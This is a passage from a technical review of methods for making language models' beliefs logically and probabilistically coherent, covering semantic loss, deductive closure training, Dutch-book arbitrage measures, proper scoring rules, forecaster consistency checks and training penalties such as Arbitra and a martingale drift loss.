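However, much of this improvement came from the model accepting both premises less often. For the rule about P, H and Z, violations fell from 1.8% of all triples to 0.2%, but among triples where the model accepted both premises, the violation rate only fell from 49.6% to 46.5%. These figures imply that the model accepted both premises in about 3.6% of triples before training and about 0.4% afterwards. It had become much more likely to label sentence pairs neutral, which satisfies the rule without requiring any conclusion. Those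 labels may often have been correct, since random captions are mostly unrelated, but there were no human labels to check them against. When Li and colleagues removed the labelled data, the penalties could push every answer to "neutral".

### Rules for facts

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) applied the semantic loss to a language model's factual beliefs. They asked the model questions such as "Is a daffodil a flower?" and took the probability of "yes" as p(A). The facts and rules came from the BeliefBank dataset (Kassner et al., 2021). The rules were general implications, such as "if something is a flower, then it is mortal". The training set had 1,072 facts about 7 entities, and the test set had 12,636 facts about 85 entities.

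The table shows results for Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. The accuracy figures are F1 scores, which suit data in which few statements are true. The last column shows how often the model accepted a rule's conclusion after accepting its premise.

| Method | F1 on test facts | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary training on the premises | 0.03 | 0.72 |
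| Semantic loss on the premises and rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary training on 75% of all training facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss with the same 75% | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Ordinary training on the premises failed because about 90% of the facts are false, so the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. The semantic loss did far better with the same premises, but it also used the rules, which supply labels for the conclusions. Ordinary training did just as well once it included most of the conclusions as labelled facts. The rules therefore probably helped in this experiment mainly by replacing labels.

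The rules therefore have to be right. The 2024 version of the work uses "if it is a bird, it can fly" as an example. Combined with the fact that a penguin is a bird, this rule would train the model to say that penguins can fly, and the model would be perfectly consistent. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that wrong rules could do harm. Someone also has to choose the rules in advance. Dragonevskiy addresses this limitation by training a second network to search for violations.

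The semantic loss is less suited to paraphrases. If a model gave the same answer a probability of 0.7 under both wordings of a question, the distance penalties described earlier would be zero, but the semantic loss would be about 0.54, because two independent coin tosses with a 0.7 chance of heads would disagree 42% of the time.

### Repair at answer time

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and correct its answers afterwards. BeliefBank, originally a system of this kind, gave a language model a memory for its beliefs. ConCoRD (Mitchell et al., 2022) collects a model's answers to related questions and uses a second model to judge which answers support or contradict each other. A solver then changes some answers so that the set fits together as well as possible. In the example above, it could accept B or reject A, depending on how confident the model was of each and on what its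 other answers implied.

ConCoRD needs no training and can't damage the model. On the BeliefBank test, it raised Macaw's F1 from 0.81 to 0.91 and the share of rules kept from 0.83 to 0.91, less than the semantic loss achieved. It also took about 3,670 seconds to answer the test questions, compared with about 2,410 for the retrained model. Calanzone and colleagues point out a more basic limitation, which is that the solver only makes answers consistent within one batch, so the same question in a different batch could get the opposite answer.

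### Deductive closure training

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) combines repair with training. The model starts with a statement that a person supplies or that it writes itself. It then writes further statements that follow from the first or contradict it, and estimates how likely each one is to be true. The method picks the most probable assignment of true and false that contains no contradiction, and the model trains on the statements marked true. For fact-checking tasks, it can also learn to label the others false. Pres and colleagues compare this to a single round of posterior regularisation.

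With the earlier numbers, statement A has a probability of 0.9 and its consequence B has 0.4. Accepting both has a probability of 0.36 and rejecting both has 0.06, so the model trains on both as true. If B had a probability of only 0.05, rejecting both would be more probable, at 0.095 against 0.045, and the model would train on both as false. A very improbable consequence can therefore lead the model to reject a statement to which it had assigned a high probability. The semantic loss would move both credences a little, whereas this method treats the more probable option as certain.

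In experiments with Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, accuracy on a test of factual claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5% without any human labels in training. Skipping the consistency check gave 77.5%, which suggests that the check matters. Training only on the model's most confident starting statements gave 80.0%, and the difference from the full method could be due to chance. In a separate test of 250 pairs of contradictory claims, the original model called both claims true in 34.4% of pairs. The full method reduced this to 19.2%, and training on the confident statements alone reduced it to 20.4%. Most of the improvement on this test seems to come from the model training on its own confident claims, with deduction adding a smaller amount.

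Deduction helped more when the model had to learn something new. A model trained on "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" often can't say who Karen Lawrence's child is. On such reversed questions about celebrities and their parents, accuracy was 2.2% after ordinary training and 48.3% after deductive closure training. For matching people to descriptions, accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 10.7%.

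Akyürek and colleagues also compared training with repair at answer time, using the same model to generate the related statements. Repair alone reached 77.7% on the factual claims, and training on the repaired statements reached 85.5%. In this comparison, the trained model had seen the test claims, but not their labels.

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training on self-generated text makes a model more accurate. Suppose at least 80% of the starting answers are right, and seeing a right one raises the chance of answering a related question correctly from 40% to at least 50%. The chance after training is then at least 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, even if every wrong starting answer leads to another wrong answer. That equals the original chance, so anything better than this worst case is an improvement. The guarantee doesn't apply if the starting answers are mostly wrong.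 The proof also covers only a simplified method without the consistency check, so although it explains why a model might learn from its own related answers, it doesn't show that contradictions help to identify the wrong ones. They warn that their method may preserve false beliefs in some subjects even as overall accuracy improves.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also satisfy every rule while getting the concepts in those rules wrong. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten 0s and 1s, and a fixed rule then compares two digits to decide whether they are different. If the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, the final answer is always right and the rule always holds. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) studies such failures, which it calls reasoning shortcuts, and ways to reduce them. They matter when someone uses the same concepts for another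 task, such as addition, where a network with the digits swapped would add 0 and 0 and get 2.

One remedy is to label some of the concepts directly. In this example, a single labelled digit would reveal the swap. Another is to train on several tasks that share the same concepts. If the network also had to give the sum of the digits, the swapped reading would produce errors. Requiring the network to redraw the image from its concepts would stop it from reading every digit as the same number, but it wouldn't prevent the swap, because the network could learn to draw a 0 whenever it had read a 1.

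Something similar may have happened when Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on implications and known facts. The trained model scored 0.98 on both factual accuracy and implications, but it gave a statement and its negation opposite answers only 1% of the time, compared with 34% before training. A model that ignored the word "not" would get scores like these, and none of the implications in its training would have exposed the mistake. When the training rules also covered negation, the model gave opposite answers 82% of the time, though its factual accuracy fell to 0.75.

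The extra rules helped less on new material. Calanzone and colleagues trained a model on facts about six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower ones. Factual accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.72, but the model gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation only 42% of the time. Its score for reasoning backwards, from "this is not an animal" to "this is not a dog", fell from 0.84 to 0.59, even though this is logically equivalent to the forward rule in its training.

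## How is incoherence among probabilities measured?

Some of the logical losses above penalise a model for being unsure, even when its uncertainty is consistent with the laws of probability. A measure of incoherence should be zero for every list of credences that some probability distribution could produce, and positive for every other list. The most direct measure is the amount of money a bettor could win from the model without risk.

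### De Finetti's theorem

For a list of claims, a possible world is a logically consistent way of making each claim true or false, written as a list of 1s (true) and 0s (false). A claim A and its negation, for example, have two possible worlds, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A probability distribution gives each world a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the credence in a claim is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. The coherent lists of credences are therefore the weighted averages of the worlds, and the set of these averages is called the worlds' convex hull.

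For A and its negation, this coherent set is the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the credences add up to 1. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) draws the set for the claims "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". It is a solid tetrahedron with a world at each corner. Each face corresponds to a rule, for example that "warm and rainy" can't be more probable than "rainy".

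The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence with gambling. If a model must accept bets at its stated probabilities, a ticket that pays 1 if A is true costs p(A), and anyone can buy or sell tickets at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes the model lose whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a list of probabilities is coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against it.

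For one direction of the proof, suppose the credences come from a probability distribution. Every bet then has an average gain of zero under that distribution, so no set of bets can win in every world. For the other direction, suppose the credences lie outside the coherent set. That set is convex, so a flat surface can separate it from the credences, and the coefficients in the surface's equation are stakes that win in every world.

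### Arbitrage profit

The theorem gives a yes or no answer, but a penalty needs an amount. With unlimited stakes, a bettor with a Dutch book could win any sum, so Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to 1 and calculate the largest gain the bettor can guarantee:

arbitrage profit = max over stakes b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over worlds w of Σ bᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is the credence in claim i, and wᵢ is 1 if the claim is true in world w and 0 otherwise. A negative stake is a bet against the claim. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly if there aren't too many worlds.

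In the earlier example, the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the bettor stakes half a unit against each claim. She collects 0.35 and 0.25 for the two tickets and pays out 0.50 on whichever claim is true, so she gains 0.10 either way.

This profit equals the distance from the credences p to the nearest coherent list, where distance is the largest change to any single credence. For example, the nearest coherent list to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4), which changes both credences by 0.1. Let c be the nearest coherent list. Under the distribution that produces c, a bettor with stakes bᵢ gains Σ bᵢ(cᵢ − pᵢ) on average, which can't exceed the distance because the stakes total at most 1. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average gain, so it can't exceed the distance either. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, shows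 that the best stakes reach this limit.

The profit is smaller when an inconsistency is spread over more claims. The weather credences from earlier (0.2 for "warm and rainy", 0.2 for "cold and rainy" and 0.6 for "rainy") also miss their target by 0.2, but the bettor has to divide her stake among three bets, so the profit is only 0.067. If a list combines two unrelated groups of claims, its arbitrage profit is the larger of the two groups' profits. The measure therefore reflects the worst inconsistency in the list, and training on it would adjust only the credences in the most profitable set of bets.

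### Why some coherent list always scores better

A bettor could exploit an incoherent language model, but this may not matter because language models rarely bet. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives a reason to avoid incoherence based on accuracy instead.

The Brier score of a credence is its squared distance from the truth, so lower is better. For credences of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not-A, the Brier scores add up to 0.34 if A is true and 0.74 if A is false. For the coherent pair (0.6, 0.4), the totals are 0.32 and 0.72. Moving to the coherent pair therefore lowers the total by 0.02 whether A is true or false. The total is the squared distance from the pair of credences to the point that represents the truth, which is (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if A is false. The shortest path from (0.7, 0.5) to the line of coherent pairs meets that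 line at a right angle, at (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras's theorem, the move lowers the total by the square of the path's length, which is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, in both cases.

Predd and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of claims, every incoherent list of probabilities has a strictly higher total penalty in every world than some coherent list. They also prove that no other list does at least as well as a coherent one in every world. De Finetti had already proved this for the Brier score, as *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) recounts. Predd and colleagues extended it to all continuous proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a Brier score of 0.24 if she says 0.6 and 0.2425 if she says 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because her expected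 error falls from 0.48 to 0.47 if she says 0.65 instead of 0.6. Each proper score has its own notion of distance and version of Pythagoras's theorem. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) later covered scores that are not simple sums over claims.

The theorem guarantees that some coherent list is better than the incoherent one, but most coherent lists may not be. For example, the only coherent pairs that beat (0.7, 0.5) in both worlds are those with p(A) between about 0.588 and 0.608. A training method that makes a model coherent without controlling which coherent credences it ends up with can therefore make it less accurate.

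The guarantee also covers only the total, because the move to (0.6, 0.4) makes one of the two credences less accurate. The theorem does not rank different forecasters either. A model with credences (0.1, 0.8) is incoherent, but if A is false it scores far better than a coherent model with credences (0.5, 0.5). Once a model is coherent, the theorem gives no reason to prefer any other coherent list, so any further improvement must come from evidence about the world.

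### Choosing a distance

Hess and Levine define incoherence as the smallest distance from the stated credences q to any coherent list p, and compare several distances. One is the sum of squared differences. For a claim and its negation, doubling this sum gives the penalty from the start of this report, (p(A) + p(not A) − 1)². Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, added up over the claims:

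KL distance = Σ [ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)) ]

Reversed KL swaps p and q in this formula. The table lists three pairs of credences in a claim and its negation, with the distance from each pair to the nearest coherent pair.

| Measure | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.99 and 0.03 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Squared distance | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
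| KL | 0.043 | 0.0055 | infinite |
| Reversed KL | 0.042 | 0.0053 | 1.39 |

Arbitrage profit and squared distance depend only on how far each pair's total is from 1, so they give 0.5 and 0.52 the same penalty as 0.99 and 0.03. KL penalises the second pair over ten times as much as the first. That seems right if small probabilities matter, because the second pair's answers put the chance that A is false at 1% and 3%. But KL becomes infinite when a model is certain of both a claim and its negation, which could make training unstable.

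The distances also give different corrections. In one of Hess and Levine's examples, exactly one of three events will happen, and the stated credences are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99. The nearest coherent list is about (0.01, 0.11, 0.89) under KL and (0.04, 0.30, 0.66) under reversed KL. Under squared distance it is (0, 0.305, 0.695). KL stays closer to the most confident answer, which helps only if that confidence is justified.

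Hess and Levine recommend KL when a forecaster corrects her own beliefs and expects to be judged by a logarithmic score, because the dominance theorem then guarantees an improvement. With a different score, the guarantee can fail. In the example with three events, the KL correction would raise the total Brier score from 1.15 to about 1.6 if the second event happened, while the squared-distance correction would lower it to 0.97. Reversed KL suits credences that are frequencies, each measured by a separate observer in independent trials. If each term is weighted by its number of trials, the nearest coherent list is the one that makes the observations most likely. One language model's answers to several questions fit this description poorly, because they all depend on the same training data.

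### Full checks and local checks

Each added claim can double the number of worlds, so 40 unrelated claims have about a trillion. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that deciding whether a list of credences is coherent is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a way to find one in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Here a solution is short, because a distribution over at most m + 1 worlds can produce any coherent list of m credences. The hard part is finding the right worlds. Even when every credence is 1, deciding whether all the claims can be true together is NP-complete.

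The check remains NP-complete even when each claim mentions at most two basic facts. Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove this using a network of points, some of them linked. For each point, the claims "red", "green" and "blue" each get a credence of 1/3. Other claims, all with credence 1, state that no point has two colours and that linked points never share a colour. These credences are coherent exactly when three colours are enough to colour every point under these rules, which is hard to determine. The check is fast if the connections between the basic facts contain no loops.

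Local checks need less computation because they test only a few credences at a time. Comparing a claim with its negation takes a single addition. However, a list of credences can pass many local checks and still be incoherent as a whole. For example, any two of the weather credences are compatible, but all three together are not.

Full coherence also demands more than any reasoner with limited time can manage. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it is true in every possible world, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to every other digit, so she would have to know them all without calculating them.

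Garrabrant and colleagues respond by limiting the bettors. They treat each credence as the price of a share that is worth 1 if the claim is true, and let the prices change from day to day while a slow process proves theorems. Their standard requires that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can earn unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. They construct an algorithm that meets this standard, whose credences become coherent in the limit and which learns many patterns before it can prove them. For example, if the late digits of π are too hard to predict, it eventually gives each one about a 10% chance of being a 7.

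Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently and may take an extremely long time to converge. Their standard still helps to justify incomplete tests, because a limited reasoner can't avoid every Dutch book but should learn to avoid those that are easy to find.

### Ten checks for forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used local checks to evaluate predictions about future events. Their ten checks include negation, paraphrase and rules for "and" and "or". Another covers conditional probability:

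p(P) × p(Q given P) = p(P and Q)

One study used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 more generated from news articles. All concerned events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. A language model then wrote negations, paraphrases and combinations of these questions. The forecasters, which used eight language models with and without written reasoning, each answered every question separately.

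Their arbitrage measure uses a logarithmic market, where the price moves as the bettor trades, instead of a fixed total stake. For a claim and its negation, the measure equals the KL distance in the table above, and the minimax argument extends this result to any list of unconditional claims. They counted a violation when the measure reached 0.01, which is roughly its value when a model's probabilities for two opposite outcomes add up to 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks on questions from the forecasting sites.

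Paleka and colleagues then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score on the original questions. A positive correlation in the table means more incoherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P or Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
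| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy much better than the negation and paraphrase checks, which coherence regularisers use most often. This is possibly because a forecaster can pass negation and paraphrase by answering 0.5 to everything, but those answers fail the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. The sample of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues excluded those that scored worse than always answering 0.5. They also note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if neither property caused the other.

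They tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a system designed to make a forecaster more consistent. It asked GPT-4o mini related questions, found the coherent list of probabilities that a bettor would use against its answers, and returned the corrected answer to the original question. The answers became more consistent on the checks the system used, but neither accuracy nor consistency on other checks reliably improved. The accuracy result is compatible with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a better total score over all the related questions, because the system returned only one of the corrected answers. Later researchers went further and trained a model on such a penalty.

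### Dutch books against fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of possible worlds small by choosing events with a simple structure. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, giving 100 stock-days. They gave each model 60 daily returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would lie in a given range. There were four ranges, and so only four possible worlds, and the ranges and their combinations made 14 events. They asked each question in a separate session. Across 15 models and many variants of the questions, they collected 365,100 answers and checked each set of events with the full linear program.

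The average arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. GPT-OSS-120B's profit was still far larger than rounding could cause. Random variation also explains little of it, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

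The more coherent models were usually also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation follows from the dominance theorem, by which an arbitrage profit of 0.2 implies that some coherent list of probabilities would lower the total Brier score by at least 0.04. That is about 0.003 for each of the 14 events, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the best and worst models. The rest could reflect general ability, as in the study by Paleka and colleagues. Several models' training data may also have included the outcomes, which would affect their accuracy scores.

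Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to find out what makes incoherence worse. When they added questions about what two stocks would do on the same day, the average profit rose by 0.0024. Adding events cannot lower the profit, so they also compared lists of equal length. Lists with stronger logical links between the events still had higher profits, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

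Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had larger effects, in some cases raising the profit about tenfold. One of the most harmful was a note from the user saying that their "gut" put the probability at around 70%. Each question went to a separate session with the same note, so the note accompanied both an event and its opposite and probably pulled both answers towards 70%. An optimistic remark about the stock also had a large effect, and even a mention of the user's morning coffee made the answers less coherent.

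Asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the profit almost to zero. The model could therefore answer coherently when it saw the related questions together, but it didn't when it saw them one at a time. These experiments cover one model and one narrow subject, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere.

*Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) found a weaker link between coherence and accuracy. It used 1,000 small artificial problems in which the evidence determines the exact probability of every event, so the error in each answer could be measured without waiting for an outcome. Of the four systems in the main comparison, Kev had the lowest average error when asked for a full list of probabilities. But the sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by an average of 0.51, compared with 0.09 for Jev, which was less accurate. The accuracy test used one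 question format while the coherence tests compared several, so Kev may simply have handled the other formats badly.

Chen and Li also measured how much of a system's error one can detect by comparing its answers. When a system gives two different probabilities for the same event, at least one must be wrong, and the average error is at least half the gap between them. In their data, this minimum was only 11% to 52% of the actual average error.

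## What happens when a model is trained to give coherent probabilities?

Paleka and colleagues corrected a forecaster's answers without changing the model. A penalty in the training loss changes the model itself, so it could also affect answers to questions that nobody checks. Dragonevskiy tested a penalty based on arbitrage profit. The argument for this penalty starts from the claim that a model can be incoherent even if it predicts the next word perfectly.

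### Disagreeing authors

In the earlier example of two authors who disagree about a claim, the best possible next-word predictor gives the claim a credence of 0.7 in formal text and 0.3 in casual text. A bettor can sell the model a ticket on the claim at 0.7 and buy one back at 0.3. The tickets cancel out, so she keeps 0.4 whether the claim is true or false. Since she made two bets, her arbitrage profit is 0.2 per unit of total stake.

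The model is coherent within each style, since its credences in the claim and its negation add up to 1. Answering 0.5 in both styles would also make it coherent across them, but would raise its average loss on the claim from 0.61 to 0.69. Next-word training therefore pushes the model away from this coherent answer, and more text of the same kind or a larger network only brings it closer to 0.7 and 0.3.

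Style is evidence about the author, but Dragonevskiy replies that a user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim. The demand for equal credences therefore covers only wordings that the model's developer has declared equivalent, and the model can't learn from the training text which wordings these are. The reply seems right even if formal writers are more often correct, because the model should then lean towards their view for every user. The argument doesn't settle which single credence the model should have, since giving any one of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 in both styles would reduce the profit to zero.

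A model trained on texts by consistent authors can still contradict itself. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) trained language models on texts by simulated authors, each with a consistent opinion about how to order some objects. The models' credences roughly matched the share of authors who agreed with each sentence. Suppose three authors list three cities from north to south as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A north of B, two put B north of C, and two put C north of A. Credences of 2/3 in all three statements are coherent, but a model that asserts every statement with a credence above 1/2 will assert all three, which cannot all be true. Betz and Richardson give a real example of this kind of contradiction, in which the language model XLM-RoBERTa put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of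 Warsaw. A penalty on incoherent credences might not correct this, because the contradiction can arise when the model turns coherent credences into assertions.

### A measurement that met its stopping rule

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy checked whether existing models were incoherent enough to be worth correcting. The plan, written in advance, was to end the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for every model. Four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters answered questions about 600 small groups of related claims. Some claims were about real capitals, mountains and rivers, and others were about invented things. The highest median was 0.024, which met the stopping rule.

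Dragonevskiy accepted this result for the chosen measure, then based a new plan on where the remaining incoherence was. The median had hidden much of it, because many of the groups tested paraphrases, "and" or transitivity (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C), and a model can pass all of these by confidently answering "yes" to everything. The larger errors were between a claim and its negation, and between formats. When Qwen2.5-7B judged the same claim as a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English, its credences differed by 0.13 on average, and by more than 0.5 for 13% of claims. The model was almost perfectly consistent about capitals, but the median profit was 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair of bets.

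This resembles what the argument about authors predicts, though Dragonevskiy notes that a match found afterwards is not a test. Ignorance may be a better explanation, since Russian and English writers are unlikely to disagree much about the lengths of rivers. Some apparent incoherence also came from the measurement. In one discarded run, the letter for an answer option was also the first piece of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers.

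### Training with and without an anchor

Dragonevskiy's training objective, Arbitra, has three parts:

task loss + λ × arbitrage profit + μ × (p − t)²

The last part, the anchor, is the Brier score (p − t)² on the claims that the penalty compares, where p is the model's credence in a claim and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. It applies only where the truth is known. In the full design, a second network called the trader searches for profitable bets while the model learns to offer none. Most of the experiments instead calculated the best bet directly. For a claim and its negation, that bet's profit is |p(A) + p(not A) − 1|/2. For one claim in two formats, it is half the difference between the credences.

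The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on claims it had not seen in training. The negation column gives the median profit and the format column gives the mean. The task loss trained the model on facts about the real world.

| Training | Runs | Negation | Between formats | Accuracy on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 0.10 | 55.3% |
| Task loss | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86.2% |
| Task loss and penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% |
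| Task loss | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Task loss, penalty and anchor | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but less coherent about negation. Adding the penalty without an anchor removed nearly all of the negation error, but its effect on accuracy varied greatly between runs. One run kept its accuracy, scoring 85.5% on facts and 97.5% on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Two others fell to chance accuracy on the chain questions because they had reached the trivial solutions described earlier.

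With the anchor, eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability, exactly the number the plan required. Average accuracy was 1.6 points above the control, about half the typical variation between runs, so the result is better evidence that the penalty did no harm than that it helped. The control also had no anchor, so even a real gain could have come from the anchor's extra labels rather than the penalty.

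Besides adding the anchor, Dragonevskiy lowered λ from 1 to 0.3 and kept the best version of the model from each run, judged by accuracy and coherence on separate questions. The lower λ wasn't essential, because four runs with the anchor and λ = 1 averaged 95.1% on the chain questions. Keeping the best version may have helped, since it can discard a model that collapses late in training.

A later experiment used the anchor without the penalty. The median negation error was 0.118, compared with 0.282 for the task loss alone and 0.0015 for the full objective. The anchor therefore accounts for part of the improvement, which makes sense because it trains the model to reject the negation of every claim labelled true. The difference between formats is the clearest evidence that the penalty had an effect of its own. The anchor alone did not reduce this difference, and the profit was 0.137 with the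 anchor alone and 0.041 with the penalty added.

### How far the effect carried over

The benefit extended to transitivity, a rule about three claims, even though training compared claims only in pairs and Dragonevskiy had predicted that it would not extend to such rules. The average profit was 0.0036 before training, 0.020 after training on facts alone and 0.0015 after training with the full objective. All three figures are small, and the transitivity questions used the same relations as the training questions, such as "higher than".

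The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from another developer. Over six runs, the mean negation error fell from 0.221 to 0.076, and accuracy was 82.2% against 77.6% for the control. Dragonevskiy then replaced the Russian equivalent of "it is not the case that" with a phrase meaning "it is false that", which had not appeared in training. The median error with the new phrase was 0.0052, well below the control's 0.126 but much higher than the almost exact zero on the familiar phrase. The model had learned something about negation in general, but part of what it learned was specific to the wording used in training.

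Another version used the trader network, without labels showing which bets were sound. Half the bets were decoys that paired a claim with the negation of an unrelated one, so they could never guarantee a profit. The trader learned to put 75% of its stakes on the sound bets, and the model became about as coherent as it had with the exact calculation, but the model's accuracy on chain questions was only 73.5%. A trader that finds violations without a list of rules would be useful for ordinary text, but these experiments used sentences built from templates.

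Dragonevskiy also made the untrained model's answers coherent by moving each group of answers to the nearest coherent credences. On claims paired with their negations, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. On claims asked in two formats, it fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. The fall is consistent with the dominance theorem, which concerns Brier scores, not accuracy. Suppose a model gives a true claim 0.6 in one format and 0.2 in another. Moving both to 0.4 lowers the total Brier score from 0.80 to 0.72, but it also puts both answers below 0.5, so the model gets both wrong instead of one.

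### Problems at seven billion parameters

Qwen2.5-7B was less stable under the same settings. Its negation error fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts and another narrowly missed the stability standard. The difference between formats shrank by slightly less than the planned factor of two. Lowering λ or strengthening the anchor prevented the collapse in four further runs, two with each change. This suggests the settings need adjusting for each model, though four runs are too few to show how reliable the new settings are.

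A more serious problem is that blanket confidence can lower a model's measured incoherence. Dragonevskiy went back to the original models and calculated how far their credences were from 0.5. In every type of check, Qwen2.5-7B was about 95% confident or more in at least nine in ten of its answers. Many of the claims were about invented things, for which a credence near 0.5 would have been appropriate. This confidence partly explains the model's near-zero median incoherence. SmolLM3-3B was confident mainly about real things, so this is not simply an effect of size. An arbitrage penalty can't correct blanket confidence, because a model that is certain of a consistent set of falsehoods gives a bettor no guaranteed profit.

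All these experiments were small. Dragonevskiy trained only a limited set of added parameters, for 1,000 steps in the first experiment, and the test claims came from the same templates as the training claims. Dragonevskiy kept the advance plans privately, so nobody outside the project can confirm when they were written.

### Credences that should not drift

Coherence also constrains how credences change over time. A forecaster's present credence must equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by their probability. This is called the martingale property. If she expects to be 80% sure of a claim tomorrow, she should already be 80% sure today. She can still expect to change her mind, for example by moving from 60% to either 90% or 30% with equal probability.

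Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, built a training loss from it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a single list, drawing each answer from its own probabilities. Its earlier answers are not new evidence, so its probabilities should stay the same on average. Instead they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The loss trains the early predictions to match the later ones:

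H(average prediction k₂ answers ahead, average prediction k₁ answers ahead), with k₁ < k₂ ≤ 6

H is the cross-entropy, and a stopped gradient keeps the later prediction fixed, so it serves as a pseudo-label, much like the teacher's output in Mean Teacher. Kim and colleagues prove that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions is at most ε for every pair of steps, the probability of any answer can change by at most √(ε/2). For example, a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of 0.1. The proof assumes that the loss covers all pairs of steps, but in practice it covered only the first six answers.

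Kim and colleagues trained Llama on just 20 groups of questions and another model, OLMo-3-7B, on 12. Drift fell sharply in both, including on two tests from which they had taken no training questions. The table gives Llama's accuracy, followed by its calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right. "Seeds" are answers the model gave when asked in the usual way, and the researchers put them at the start of the list.

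| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 61.2%, 0.246 | 80.5%, 0.125 | 78.0%, 0.107 |
| Long list, no seeds | 46.0%, 0.176 | 62.6%, 0.162 | 50.0%, 0.127 |
| Long list, five seeds | 61.2%, 0.128 | 80.7%, 0.126 | 78.0%, 0.197 |
| Trained, five seeds | 62.2%, 0.157 | 80.5%, 0.085 | 77.0%, 0.067 |

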